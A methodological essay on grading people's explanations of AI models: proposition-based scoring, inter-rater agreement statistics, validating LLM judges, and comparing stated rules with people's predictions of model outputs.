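The rule about qualified people who are turned down was the hardest, and participants scored 0.11 lower on it than on the first rule. Several wrote that they didn't see why qualified candidates were not hired. This suggests that the odd situation in the rule confused them, and that a more natural example might have helped.

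People who disliked or disagreed with their rule tended to understand it slightly better, with a correlation of about 0.11. How confident people felt about applying the rule was moderately correlated with their scores in Study 1 but unrelated to them in Study 2.

### Counting propositions

Whole-answer grades do not show which part of an account was wrong. Counting propositions does. The share that Hoffman and colleagues calculate from the expert's propositions is the recall, and another figure, precision, is needed to register false beliefs:

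- Recall = matched propositions / propositions in the reference
- Precision = correct propositions / propositions in the account

The harmonic mean combines the two:

- Harmonic mean = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is low if either figure is low, unlike an ordinary average. If someone writes down 20 guesses about the loan model, including all four right ones, their recall is 1 and their precision is 0.2. The ordinary average of these figures is 0.6, but the harmonic mean is 0.33.

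| Person | Recall | Precision | Harmonic mean | Three-level grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.67 | Partly correct |
| B | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.89 | Correct, or partly correct if additions count |
| C | 0/4 = 0 | 0/1 = 0 | 0 | Incorrect |

On recall alone, B gets full marks despite believing that the model refuses everyone over 60. Precision picks up the false rule. It also shows that A, who knows less, has said nothing that the grader counts as false. (The formula would divide by zero for C, so by convention the harmonic mean is 0.)

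A true statement that isn't in the reference counts towards precision but not recall. If A had correctly added that the model ignores the applicant's postcode, A's precision would still be 1, even though the engineer's reference doesn't mention postcodes. The grader therefore has to check statements outside the reference with the engineer or against the model, because marking them all as false would penalise people for knowing things the engineer didn't write down.

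These numbers are less exact than they look because they depend on how strictly the grader reads each statement. A said "high debt", not "debt payments above 40% of income", but still gets full credit in the table. A stricter grader could judge the statement too vague to match and also false, since someone with high debt and six years in the same job may well get a loan. A would then have one match out of four and one correct statement out of two, and the harmonic mean for the same account would fall from 0.67 to 0.33.

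Recall also depends on how the grader splits the reference into propositions. If "debt counts against the applicant" and "the limit is 40%" are separate, the reference has five propositions and A's recall is 0.40 instead of 0.50. The grader should therefore split the reference before reading any accounts.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* compared what participants said about their program with the code they had submitted, one design decision at a time. Everyone is graded against the same checklist this way, and the code shows what the program does. The descriptions were significantly more accurate when participants had used Aporia, a tool that records design decisions. Few models come with a list of decisions, so the model expert usually has to write one.

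Proposition counts work least well when rules depend on one another. A clerk might write that high debt and missed payments each lead to refusal, but that five years in one job make up for either. The clerk has every factor right and only applies the exception too broadly. Hoffman and colleagues' method can show this mistake because it also counts concepts and relations. Their expert's text on cruise control contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. The clerk would do well on concepts and lose marks on relations, so a trainer would know what to correct.

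### Weighting propositions

All four propositions count equally in the table's figures. The engineer might object that debts and missed payments decide most applications, while the exception for long service rarely comes up. If the rules on debts and missed payments get a weight of 4 each and the other two propositions a weight of 1 each, A's recall rises from 0.50 to 0.80.

It is better to weight each proposition by how many decisions people would get wrong if they didn't know it or believed its opposite than by how many decisions each rule settles in the model's records. Counting settled decisions would give the fourth proposition no weight, since a factor that plays no part settles nothing, but knowing that proposition would have saved C from error. Rare rules may still deserve extra weight if mistakes about them have serious consequences.

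False statements need weights as well. B's precision falls by the same amount for the rule about age as for a wrong detail about the application form, although the first error might mean B is turning away every customer over 60. The researcher can set a larger penalty for serious errors, as in the tic-tac-toe study, where people lost 15 points for claiming that the AI learns.

Anderson and colleagues used a simpler scheme. Their strategy-game AI had four basic concepts, such as maximising its score, and each was worth 25%. Participants earned a little extra for finer points, such as saying that the AI maximised its *future* score, and lost a little for errors, such as saying that it tried to preserve its health. Changing these small amounts made little difference to the comparisons between groups. This check was useful, but it did not vary the four main weights. Those would be worth varying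 too, especially if some concepts are much easier to notice than others.

### Can grades be averaged?

Researchers often code incorrect, partly correct and correct explanations as 0, 1 and 2 and average the scores. This assumes that the two steps are equal, but the evidence is against it. In Saha and colleagues' Study 1, people with *partially correct* explanations scored 2.79 points more on the comprehension questions than people with *incorrect* ones, but only 0.68 less than people with *correct* ones. In Study 2, most of the difference was between *partially correct* and *correct*. The steps on Popowski and colleagues' scale also corresponded to unequal gains in how accurately people predicted the rankings. Accuracy was 55% at grade 0, 90% at grade 2 and 97.5% at grade 3.

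Unequal steps between grades can change a study's conclusion. For example, two training courses might have four clerks each. After the first course, two clerks give correct accounts and two give incorrect ones. After the second, all four give partly correct accounts. If incorrect, partly correct and correct accounts are graded 0, 1 and 2, both courses average 1. If each grade is instead replaced by the average comprehension score that went with it in Study 1, the second course scores higher, 7.03 to 5.98. With the values from Study 2, the first course scores higher, 0.68 to 0.58.

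It is safest to report how many people got each grade. A reader can then see that one course produced two experts and two failures, which may matter more to the bank than any average. To compare groups, researchers can use statistical tests that rely only on the order of the grades. They can also compare averages if one group has both the larger share of correct accounts and the larger share that are at least partly correct, because its average will then be higher however the grades are spaced. Both methods require ordered grades, so they make sense for Saha and colleagues' five codes only if the researcher can defend an order for them, and *neither* and *none* have no obvious place in one.

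Proposition scores don't solve the problem, because every matched proposition adds the same amount to the score. Learning about missed payments will probably help a clerk more than learning about the exception for long service.

### Vague, contradictory and missing answers

Many people list factors without saying how they work. One participant in Popowski and colleagues' study thought the ranking had something to do with views, retweets, the date and whether a post was about Trump or Biden. Nearly everyone who described a combination of several features left out how they fitted together. Such an answer is hard to disprove, because some combination of the features would probably explain the rankings. A similar answer for the loan model would be "it looks at your debts, your job and missed payments". All three matter, but the answer doesn't state a rule, so it deserves credit for concepts and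 none for propositions. Short answers can also get too much credit. Baer and colleagues, who graded accounts as correct, incorrect or none, warn that a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct without showing full understanding.

People also hedge, writing that they aren't sure or that the rule is one thing but maybe another. It seems fair to grade the answer and record the doubt separately, since a hesitant correct answer is still correct. But if the clerk writes "it's the debts, or maybe the income", giving full credit for the debts would reward listing every possibility. Asking the clerk to choose one solves this with little extra effort.

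Contradictions need a similar rule. A clerk who writes in one place that long service helps and in another that job history is irrelevant shouldn't get credit for the true statement, unless the text makes clear which one the clerk believes. Often it does, because the person is describing a change of mind, and the grader should then mark the final theory. One participant in the ranking experiment first thought that the time of posting decided the order, then added replies, retweets and likes to the theory after getting some practice questions wrong. In the tic-tac-toe study, the researchers gave less weight to answers given during the games, partly because participants were still forming their views then.

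A missing answer can mean that someone has no idea, is in a hurry or dislikes writing. Of the 1,250 people in the ranking experiment, 85 said they had no idea what the algorithm did, so they were coded as having no features in their mental model. Having no idea is different from being wrong, because a clerk with no idea will probably ask a colleague, while C may confidently tell a high earner with a missed payment to expect a loan. Both would get 0 on the harmonic mean, so "no answer" should have its own code.

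Leaving out people who give no explanation can make a model look easier to explain than it is. Saha and colleagues removed participants who gave nonsensical or off-topic answers but kept a code for those who gave no answer or said they were confused. Suppose ten clerks are asked to explain the loan model, and four are correct, three are incorrect and three write nothing. Then 40% of all the clerks are correct, but 57% of those who answered are. If the three wrote nothing because they didn't understand the model, 40% is the right figure. If they were called away to serve customers, 57% is probably closer, but the researcher would have to ask them again to be sure.

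## Do graders agree, and can a language model do the grading?

A clerk's grade should not depend on who reads the account. To check this, researchers have two people grade the same accounts separately and compare the results. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of accounts that get the same grade from both. Raw agreement can be high even when the graders haven't read the accounts. If each grader marks 90 of 100 accounts incorrect at random and the other 10 correct, they will agree on about 82.

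### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far the graders got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement is the sum, over all grades, of the share of accounts to which one grader gave that grade multiplied by the share to which the other grader gave it. For the two random graders, this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so their kappa is 0. Graders who agree on everything have a kappa of 1.

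In the curve experiment by Baer and colleagues, two coders sorted 200 descriptions of the AI's rule into correct, incorrect and none. They agreed on 173, or 86.5%, with a kappa of .745. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

- Chance agreement = (0.865 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.47

So the coders would have agreed on about 47% of the descriptions by chance, and their actual agreement was three quarters of the way from there to 100%. Chance agreement was that high because the codes were unevenly spread. In the final coding, 126 descriptions were coded as incorrect and the other two codes had 37 each. Two people who assigned codes at random in those proportions would agree 46.5% of the time.

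The same coders also noted which participants had described only the heatmap and not the curve. They agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only a little higher, at .841. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was about 81% because few participants had done this.

If one grade is very common, kappa can be low even when the graders nearly always agree, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement. For example, if two graders each mark 4 of 100 accounts correct and have only 2 of those in common, they agree on 96 accounts, but kappa is 0.48. The low kappa is a reason for concern, because the graders agree on only two of the six accounts that either of them marked correct. But six accounts are very few, and the researcher should have them grade a larger number of correct accounts before blaming the graders.

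### Ordered grades

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. On a match scale, however, a disagreement between "incorrect" and "correct" is worse than one involving "partly correct". Weighted kappa therefore gives partial credit when two grades are different but close. *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* explains that the formula stays the same, but the partial credit counts towards both the observed and the chance agreement. With three grades, the commonly used quadratic weights give three quarters of a point for grades one step apart and nothing for grades two steps apart.

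Two pairs of graders might each read 100 accounts of the loan model. All four graders mark 50 accounts incorrect, 30 partly correct and 20 correct, and both pairs disagree on 20 accounts:

| | Same grade | One step apart | Two steps apart | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Second pair | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

The first pair probably needs a clearer definition of "partly correct". The graders in the second pair seem to have read the reference differently. Weighted kappa depends on the weights chosen, so researchers should report which ones they used. If grades one step apart earn half a point instead, the weighted kappas are 0.76 and 0.51.

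Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

- Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It can also account for how far apart two grades are, and it works with more than two graders and with missing grades, which is useful if three people share the grading and not all of them read every account.

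Researchers often sort these figures into fixed bands. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of hospital pharmacists, calls an alpha of 0.80 or more high and anything below 0.67 poor. Baer and colleagues' kappa of .745 would be "substantial" under one common scheme, while the scheme in *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography* would put it just below "excellent". These cut-offs are conventions, and how much grading error is acceptable depends on how the grade is used. A bank can accept more error when comparing two training courses than when deciding whether a particular clerk may approve loans.

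### How to grade

Graders need a codebook, which is a set of written instructions with sample accounts for each grade and rules for questions such as whether "high debt" matches "above 40% of monthly income". Clearer instructions can improve agreement a good deal. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) describes a rewritten checklist for judging how well studies are reported. Agreement (kappa) between a human expert and five language models ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 with the old version and from 0.41 to 0.72 with the new one. Some of the gain may come from differences between the studies, because the researchers used the old version on one set of studies and the new version on three sets.

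Graders also shouldn't know which group a participant was in. A grader who expects trained clerks to do better may read their vague sentences generously, which could make the training appear to work even if it didn't. If the researcher plans to compare the grades with how well each clerk predicted the model's decisions, hiding the prediction results from graders is just as important. Mixing the groups' accounts in random order also helps, because graders tend to become stricter or more lenient as they go.

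Graders should each finish grading before they discuss anything, and the reliability figure should come from those initial grades, because agreement is 100% by definition once they have settled their disagreements. In Baer and colleagues' study, both coders used the same guidelines and coded all 200 descriptions before discussing the 27 on which they differed. Baer and colleagues don't mention whether the coders knew which heatmaps a participant had seen. The codes the coders settled on are probably better than either coder's own, although one coder may sometimes have just given in. Only a second pair of coders could show how much better they are.

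### What grading errors do to a study's results

Suppose that 60% of trained clerks and 20% of untrained clerks give correct accounts, and that a grader misjudges one in ten correct accounts and one in ten incorrect ones. The grader will then mark 58% of the trained clerks' accounts and 26% of the untrained clerks' accounts as correct. This shrinks the gap from 40 points to 32, and the study needs roughly one and a half times as many clerks to detect it as reliably.

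Correlations shrink as well, according to a standard formula from test theory:

- Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the grades × reliability of the other measure)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people. If it is 0.64 for the grades and 0.81 for a test of how well people predict the model, a true correlation of 0.50 between the two will appear as 0.36. (Kappa is a different quantity, so using it in this formula gives only a rough idea.) A weak correlation may therefore mean that explaining and predicting are different abilities, or only that the grading was poor. Baer and colleagues raise the second possibility about their own coding of short answers.

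This assumes the errors are random. If the grader is harsher on one group, the errors can create a false gap between groups or hide a real one.

### Language models as graders

Reading several hundred accounts twice can take days, so many researchers now use a large language model (LLM) as a grader, or "LLM judge". These judges can agree closely with people on short factual answers, which are easier to grade than descriptions of rules. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports kappas of at least 0.93 between a judge and two people on such answers.

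Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to judge such descriptions in Hero's Journey, a set of text adventure games with hidden rules. In one game, a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that will defeat it, and its role determines the weapon's colour. Language models read records of past adventures and then described the rule in their own words. The judge compared each description with the known rule. It was instructed to give 2 points for the right structure in any wording, 1 for a description that missed an important aspect, such as how class and role interact, and 0 for the wrong structure.

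Two people graded 99 of the descriptions on the same scale. They agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.795 and with the judge at 0.84 and 0.79, so the judge did about as well as a third person would have. But the judge may not do as well on people's explanations. Hero's Journey tests language models, and its judge was told to grade a model's explanation. People may write less tidily than models do, as when a busy clerk writes "debts mostly". Seven people also played the games and had their descriptions of the rules scored, but Zheng and colleagues give no separate agreement figure for them. The 99 descriptions also included 33 at each score, although most of the models' descriptions scored 0. Alpha would probably be lower in the natural mix, because agreement on the common score would count for less.

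Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, had a judge compare decision rules. Their AI system observes choices between two products rated by experts and writes theories to explain them. In one test, the choices came from a known strategy, such as counting how many experts favour each product. The judge rated how similar each theory's rule was to the true one, from 0 (unrelated) through 0.5 (a recognisable variant) to 1 (the same rule), ignoring differences in wording, terminology and parameter values. It rated each theory three times, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

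The average was 0.70 when the choices followed the strategy exactly, 0.60 when coin flips replaced half of them and 0.53 when coin flips replaced three quarters. A judge that responds to what the theories claim should produce this pattern. But the paper's description of the method mentions no comparison with human graders, and the theories again came from a language model, which supplied program code as well as text. The instruction to disregard parameter values also wouldn't suit the loan model, because a clerk who thinks the debt limit is 60% of income instead of 40% will be wrong about many applicants.

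*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) used a language model to grade descriptions written by people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to find the rule behind such triples, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded 504 final guesses and marked a guess correct only if it gave this as the sole requirement, so "even numbers increasing by 2" was incorrect. By this grading, 29.5% of the people who saw random examples found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those with an unmodified chatbot.

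Batista and Griffiths report no human check of the coding, though the guesses were short enough for one person to read all 504 in an afternoon. The task is easy for a language model, and coding errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The 5.9% is less certain, because if the coder had accepted 3 in every 100 wrong guesses, about half of the apparent discoveries in that group would be errors.

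### Where LLM judges go wrong

Language models often have trouble giving partial credit. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5 72B graded students' short answers to science questions by comparing them with reference answers. It matched the human grades 76% of the time (kappa 0.51) when there were two possible grades, but only 57% of the time (kappa 0.34) when there were five. It was more lenient than the human graders and most often confused correct answers with partly correct ones. Qwen 2.5 72B is an older model, and newer ones would probably do better.

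But *KoAGE* (2026), which tested recent models on new Korean words, found the same weakness. Candidate judges correctly graded 96–97% of definitions already known to be right or wrong. On 300 actual answers from a language model, agreement was only 79–81%, and most disagreements were over whether a match was partial or exact. A judge that does well on clear cases may therefore be less reliable on real explanations.

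The direction of the errors also matters. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language-model judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers to legal questions, a kappa of about 0.74, which is almost the same as for Baer and colleagues' coders. But people accepted 10.8% of all the answers when the judge rejected them, partly because it marked down answers that were right but underspecified. The reverse happened with only 0.9%. The human raters graded 72% of the answers as correct, and the judge 62%. Many people's accounts of a model are right but underspecified, so such a judge could make the model look harder to explain than it is. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, points out that a high correlation with human grades would not reveal this strictness, because a judge that is equally strict with everyone still ranks the answers correctly.

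If a judge is equally strict with every group, comparisons between groups stay roughly intact, but uneven strictness can distort them. In *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026), the judge gave credit more readily to one system's short answers than to another's lists, and blind human grading changed the gap between the two systems. If one training course teaches clerks to write in bullet points, a difference in scores from such a judge could reflect style rather than understanding.

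Small changes to the instructions can also make a language model grade less accurately. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) used LLMs to grade a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Their best LLM set-up was off by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, while two human graders differed by 2.61. But adding a short preamble about being a strict grader made 14 of 17 openly available models far less accurate, and three of them stopped grading altogether. Researchers should therefore fix the model version and the exact prompt before grading begins.

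### Good scores without reading the explanation

A scorer can also look good because the test data reveal the answers. Chen (2026) found this in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a study of automated interpretability, which uses language models to explain the inner workings of other models. Researchers split a model's activity into many "features", each of which responds to certain kinds of text, and have a language model explain each one in a phrase, such as "names of months". To score the phrase, another model reads snippets of text with some tokens (words or parts of words) marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the phrase. If the explanation is good, the scoring model should answer "yes" where the feature was active and "no" elsewhere.

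Chen examined 1,001 stored scoring runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The software had cut the snippets around the point where a feature was most active, so that point was exactly in the middle of 91.3% of the active snippets. A rule that labels a snippet active whenever its middle token is marked, without using the explanation, reached an accuracy of 0.979 (averaged over active and inactive snippets). The language models that read the explanations reached 0.838. Counting the marks worked almost as well as the middle-token rule, at 0.969, because inactive snippets had more of them. The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. If the marks on inactive snippets are placed at random instead, the middle-token rule's accuracy drops to 0.880.

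A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good. However, Chen did not find that the language models had used the shortcuts, and a preregistered test with another scorer did not show that the middle-token cue had changed which features ranked highest. On snippets cut at random points, that scorer's predictions correlated with the features' activity at 0.331. When Chen shuffled the explanations, the correlation fell to 0.013, so the scorer was using them.

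A judge that compares a clerk's account of a model with the engineer's can't use these shortcuts, because the account has no marked tokens and the judge grades it directly instead of using it to predict something. But there may be other shortcuts. Correct accounts might be longer, or a single word might identify them, as "peaks" could in Baer and colleagues' experiment. Chen's controls are easy to adapt. The researcher can check whether the judge agrees with human graders better than a crude rule does, such as "correct if the account has more than 20 words". The researcher can also give the judge the reference for a different model, and nearly all the accounts should then fail.

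### Testing a judge before using it

The main test compares the judge's grades with people's grades on a sample of accounts. The sample should come from the same kind of people as the accounts the judge will grade, and they should be asked in the same way. At least two people should grade the sample by the procedure above, and the researcher should not have used any of it to write the judge's prompt. A random sample shows how accurately the judge grades the usual mix of accounts. The researcher can add accounts with rare grades but should keep those results separate. Reports should list errors by direction (too high or too low) and by group.

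A common standard is for the judge to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) applies it by comparing the judge's kappas to the ten kappas between pairs of five experts. The standard is easy to meet if people disagree a lot, in which case the codebook needs revising before anyone tests a judge.

The researcher should also write some accounts to find specific weaknesses. For the updated loan model, these could include:

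- a paraphrase: "You're turned down if over two fifths of your monthly pay goes on debts, unless you've had the same job for five years."
- a fluent wrong answer: "The model takes a balanced view of affordability, so a strong salary can make up for a recent missed payment."
- a clumsy right answer: "debt over 40 pct = no but 5 yrs same job ok. missed paymt last yr always no. salary dont matter"

The paraphrase should get the same grade as the plain statement of those two rules, and the clumsy answer should get full marks. The fluent answer should lose marks because it is wrong about both salary and missed payments. The test should also change a single word in a correct account, such as "always" to "never", to see whether the grade drops. A person should check the paraphrases, because some of the synonym swaps that lowered agreement in Deng and colleagues' study had changed the meaning of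 the answer. The test should include near-empty answers too. The judge in that study rejected over 90% of such answers and other attempts to fool it, but it sometimes gave credit for the single word "solution" as if that word contained the reference answer.

If a judge is good only on clear cases, people can grade the rest. Deng and colleagues ran their judge ten times on each answer and kept a grade only if enough runs agreed. On the five-grade scale, the strictest setting raised accuracy from 59.3% to 64.1%, but the judge then graded only 54% of the answers. More than a third of those grades were still wrong, so a judge can repeat the same mistake across runs. For a few hundred short accounts, having people grade them all may be less work than testing a judge properly.

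### Agreement and validity

Graders must agree reasonably well for their grades to be usable, but agreement doesn't make the grades valid. If the engineer's reference leaves out a postcode rule that the model has learned, two careful graders will both mark down a clerk who noticed it, and their kappa could be 1. An LLM judge would probably do the same. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges given only a reference miss what it leaves out, and that averaging several judges cannot remove an error they share.

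The scale can be at fault even if the reference is right. A codebook that gives full marks for any mention of debts would raise kappa, because spotting a word is easier than deciding whether someone has understood a rule, but it would make the grades less useful. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, saw a similar problem when they had 21 LLM judges pick the better of two answers. Two of the judges gave nearly the same verdicts when they repeated the task, yet strongly favoured answers in one position, regardless of content.

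To test the reference, the researcher has to compare it with the model's behaviour on new cases. The grading scale needs a separate test, such as checking whether clerks with higher grades are also better at predicting who will get a loan.

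## Can people who state the rule also predict the model?

Forward simulation tests whether people can predict a model's outputs on new cases. The test compares their predictions with the model's actual outputs, so it needs neither a reference explanation nor a grader, and it doesn't penalize people for writing badly.

Prediction results seem likely to agree with graded accounts, since someone who knows a rule should be able to apply it to a new case, and someone who keeps predicting correctly has presumably learned the rule. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, build this expectation into their definition, under which people understand a model's rules if they can use the rules they have inferred to predict its output. The two measures rose together in the ranking experiment by Popowski and colleagues.

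Prediction tests differ in how much help people get. Colin and colleagues hide the explanations during the test, because an explanation that gives away the output would let people score perfectly without understanding the model. Hiding them means the test partly measures memory. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted what an AI would say about wines or mushrooms. Those who had learned from a decision tree predicted significantly worse from memory than with the tree on the screen. This was not the case for people who had learned from a list of weights, which shows how much each attribute counts.

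A prediction score also needs a baseline. In one of Colin and colleagues' tests, people learned to predict how an AI would sort pictures of leaves into two classes. Participants who had seen the AI's outputs but no explanations correctly predicted 79% of new outputs by their third session, so a score of 80% on that task would be almost no evidence that an explanation helped.

### Stating and predicting in the same people

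In the curve experiment by Baer and colleagues, every participant both predicted the simulated AI's classifications and described its rule, so the two abilities can be compared directly. In one group, the heatmap covered exactly the stretch of curve whose peak or valley decided the class. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it lay on that stretch. After the practice trials, participants predicted the AI's classifications of 20 more curves without feedback.

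The heatmap stayed on the screen during the test, but it could not reveal the answer because it marked only a place on the curve. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Heatmap in the right place | Mean accuracy | Correct rule | Wrong rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

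Accuracy was clearly lower with heatmaps at 70% and 55% correctness than with fully correct ones. From 100% to 85%, the data are consistent with both no drop and a drop of almost 15 points. Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%.

These averages combine very different scores. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, some people predicted very well and others hardly better than chance, with fewer in between. Worse heatmaps mainly reduced the number who did well, and in the two lowest groups nobody got more than 15 of the 20 curves right. Correct statements of the rule became rare at the same point, so the two measures give similar results when whole groups are compared.

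People's accounts and predictions agree less well for individuals. With fully correct heatmaps, 12 of the 14 people who stated the rule also predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves, which fewer than one person in a hundred would manage by guessing. But 11 of the other 37 also reached that score, though nine of them described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. A correct account was therefore good evidence that someone could predict the model, but failing to give one was only weak evidence that they couldn't. A researcher who relied on accounts alone would have missed 11 of the 23 accurate predictors.

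At 85%, even a correct account was a weak sign. Only 8 of the 17 people who stated the rule reached 16 correct predictions.

### Good predictions with a wrong rule

The nine people who predicted well but described a wrong rule may have had a skill they couldn't put into words. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports the classic evidence for such skills. In its experiments, practice made people better at controlling a simulated system but no better at answering written questions about it.

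Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, describe one of the tasks. Participants ran a sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ, and tried to keep the output at 9,000 tons. With workers in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons, the factory followed this equation:

- New output = 2 × new workforce − previous output

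If the factory had just produced 5,000 tons and a participant employed 800 workers, the next output would be 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. On about two thirds of the turns, chance moved the result up or down by 1,000 tons.

In a typical question on the questionnaire, people were given the current workforce and output, and a new workforce, and had to predict the next output, which is a small forward simulation. They did not have to state this equation. The result therefore shows that people can learn to control a system without being able to predict what it will do in situations someone else has picked. It is weaker evidence that people can predict a system without being able to state its rule, which Baer and colleagues seem to have found.

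Berry and Broadbent found that people who controlled the factory better tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Buchner and colleagues, who include Berry, point out that good controllers keep the factory near its target and so see fewer different situations, which may explain the result. In their first experiment, 38 students answered 56% of the questions correctly when they had met the situation before, and 39% when they hadn't. This explanation is simpler than that of some psychologists, who took Berry and Broadbent's result as a sign of two competing ways of learning.

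Limited experience can't be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, some participants had to reach a new target in each round. They saw more situations than participants with a constant target but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 out of 24, compared with 9.7).

In later experiments, Berry and Broadbent found that performance and explicit knowledge are more closely connected when the link between a decision and its effect is easier to notice. The link in the curve task was hard to notice because the curves contained many random bumps about as large as the ones that mattered. A skill that people can't describe is therefore a plausible explanation in that task, but people had little time to develop one with only 20 practice curves.

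People may also have used a different rule that happened to work. This does happen. In one case, people mistook a ranking by likes for one by replies and still predicted it well. In the curve task, someone might have noticed that the line climbs at the start of the marked stretch in class A. A peak begins with a climb, so this person would often predict correctly, but the answer "upward trend" would count as wrong.

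This can't explain every kind of wrong answer. Some participants said that the AI used the location of the highlighted area. The researchers had placed the peaks and valleys at random, so location couldn't help predict the class. Anyone who gave this answer and still predicted well must have known something they didn't state. It would help to know how many of the nine gave this kind of answer and how many described a trend.

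Some people may also have held a correct belief but described it poorly. Everyone in the study had at least a bachelor's degree, but few people have practice in describing unlabelled curves, and the study asked only one open question about the rule. Across the four groups, 23 people wrote only about the heatmap, and some of them may have thought the question was about the display. Baer and colleagues suggest interviews or having people think aloud while they predict. A simpler check would be to ask people afterwards to draw a typical class A curve. Someone who wrote about "variation" but draws a peak in the marked stretch had trouble putting the rule into words.

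Lenient grading does not explain why some people predicted the model accurately without giving a correct account of its rule. Stricter coders would have rejected some of the answers that were accepted, which would have increased the number of such people.

### A correct rule with poor predictions

However, lenient grading may have credited some people with stating the rule when they didn't fully know it, which would explain why they predicted badly. A person can write "peaks" after noticing peaks throughout the curve without knowing which one matters.

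The cut-off of 16 correct predictions creates some mismatches by itself. Someone whose long-run accuracy is 80% will score below 16 out of 20 more than a third of the time by chance. Four or five of the nine people at 85% who fell short might have passed if tested again, assuming their true accuracy was near the cut-off, but it could equally have been much lower.

Applying the rule was also difficult. The random bumps sometimes partly hid the peak or valley, so even someone who applied the rule perfectly might have got some curves wrong. At 85%, the heatmap also covered an irrelevant part of the curve, where a random bump could look like the peak or valley that mattered. This would explain why stating the rule without predicting well was much more common in this group than in the group with fully correct heatmaps (9 of 17 people compared with 2 of 14), although the numbers are small.

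Berry and Broadbent found a similar gap between knowing and doing. Telling people how to control the system improved their answers to questions about it but not their control of it. Control improved only when they also talked through what they were doing. Talking without the instructions had no effect on either. People seem to have needed both the information and a reason to keep using it during the task. A user who can repeat a correct explanation of a model may likewise need a reason to use it when predicting what the model will do.

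### Better descriptions without better predictions

An earlier experiment, run in September and October 2018, found a gap between groups. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives the fuller account of the strategy-game study. The AI had learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with points as the reward. At each of the 14 decisions, it attacked an object in one of four quarters of a map.

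The participants were students who had never taken an AI course, split into four groups of about 31. The first group saw only the game. The second also saw the reward bars with the AI's point forecasts. The third saw the game with saliency maps, which used bright colours to mark the objects that most affected those forecasts. The fourth saw the game with both the bars and the maps.

The four basic concepts in the scoring key came from the AI's designers, who wanted it to act consistently, maximise its score, attack enemies rather than friends, and prefer large, healthy targets. Two researchers coded a fifth of the answers and agreed on 90% of them, then one of the two coded the rest.

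Only the group that saw both displays did significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The published figures imply a gap of about 23 points, on a scale where full marks for the basic concepts are 100. People seem to have learned different things from the two displays. Of the 46 people who said that the AI tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the reward bars, as had all eight who noticed that it was needlessly afraid of harming its own side. Of the 15 who noticed that the AI behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the saliency maps.

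One display alone may still help, since groups of 31 are too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who hadn't, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was less clear (p = 0.086).

Participants also predicted each of the AI's 14 decisions before seeing it. The group with both displays had no general advantage. It had the lowest accuracy at decisions 6, 9 and 11, where the group with no explanation had the highest. Anderson and colleagues blame information overload. People with both displays had to interpret the reward bars and up to four rows of saliency maps, with at most eight minutes for each decision after the first, and some complained that this was confusing.

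Three decisions are weak evidence of overload, though it is plausible. With four groups and 14 decisions, each group would come last three or four times by chance. Each group also came first several times. The reward bars, for instance, helped people see that the AI ignored enemy tanks if it had anything else to attack. It is safer to conclude that the two displays improved people's descriptions but did not reliably improve their predictions.

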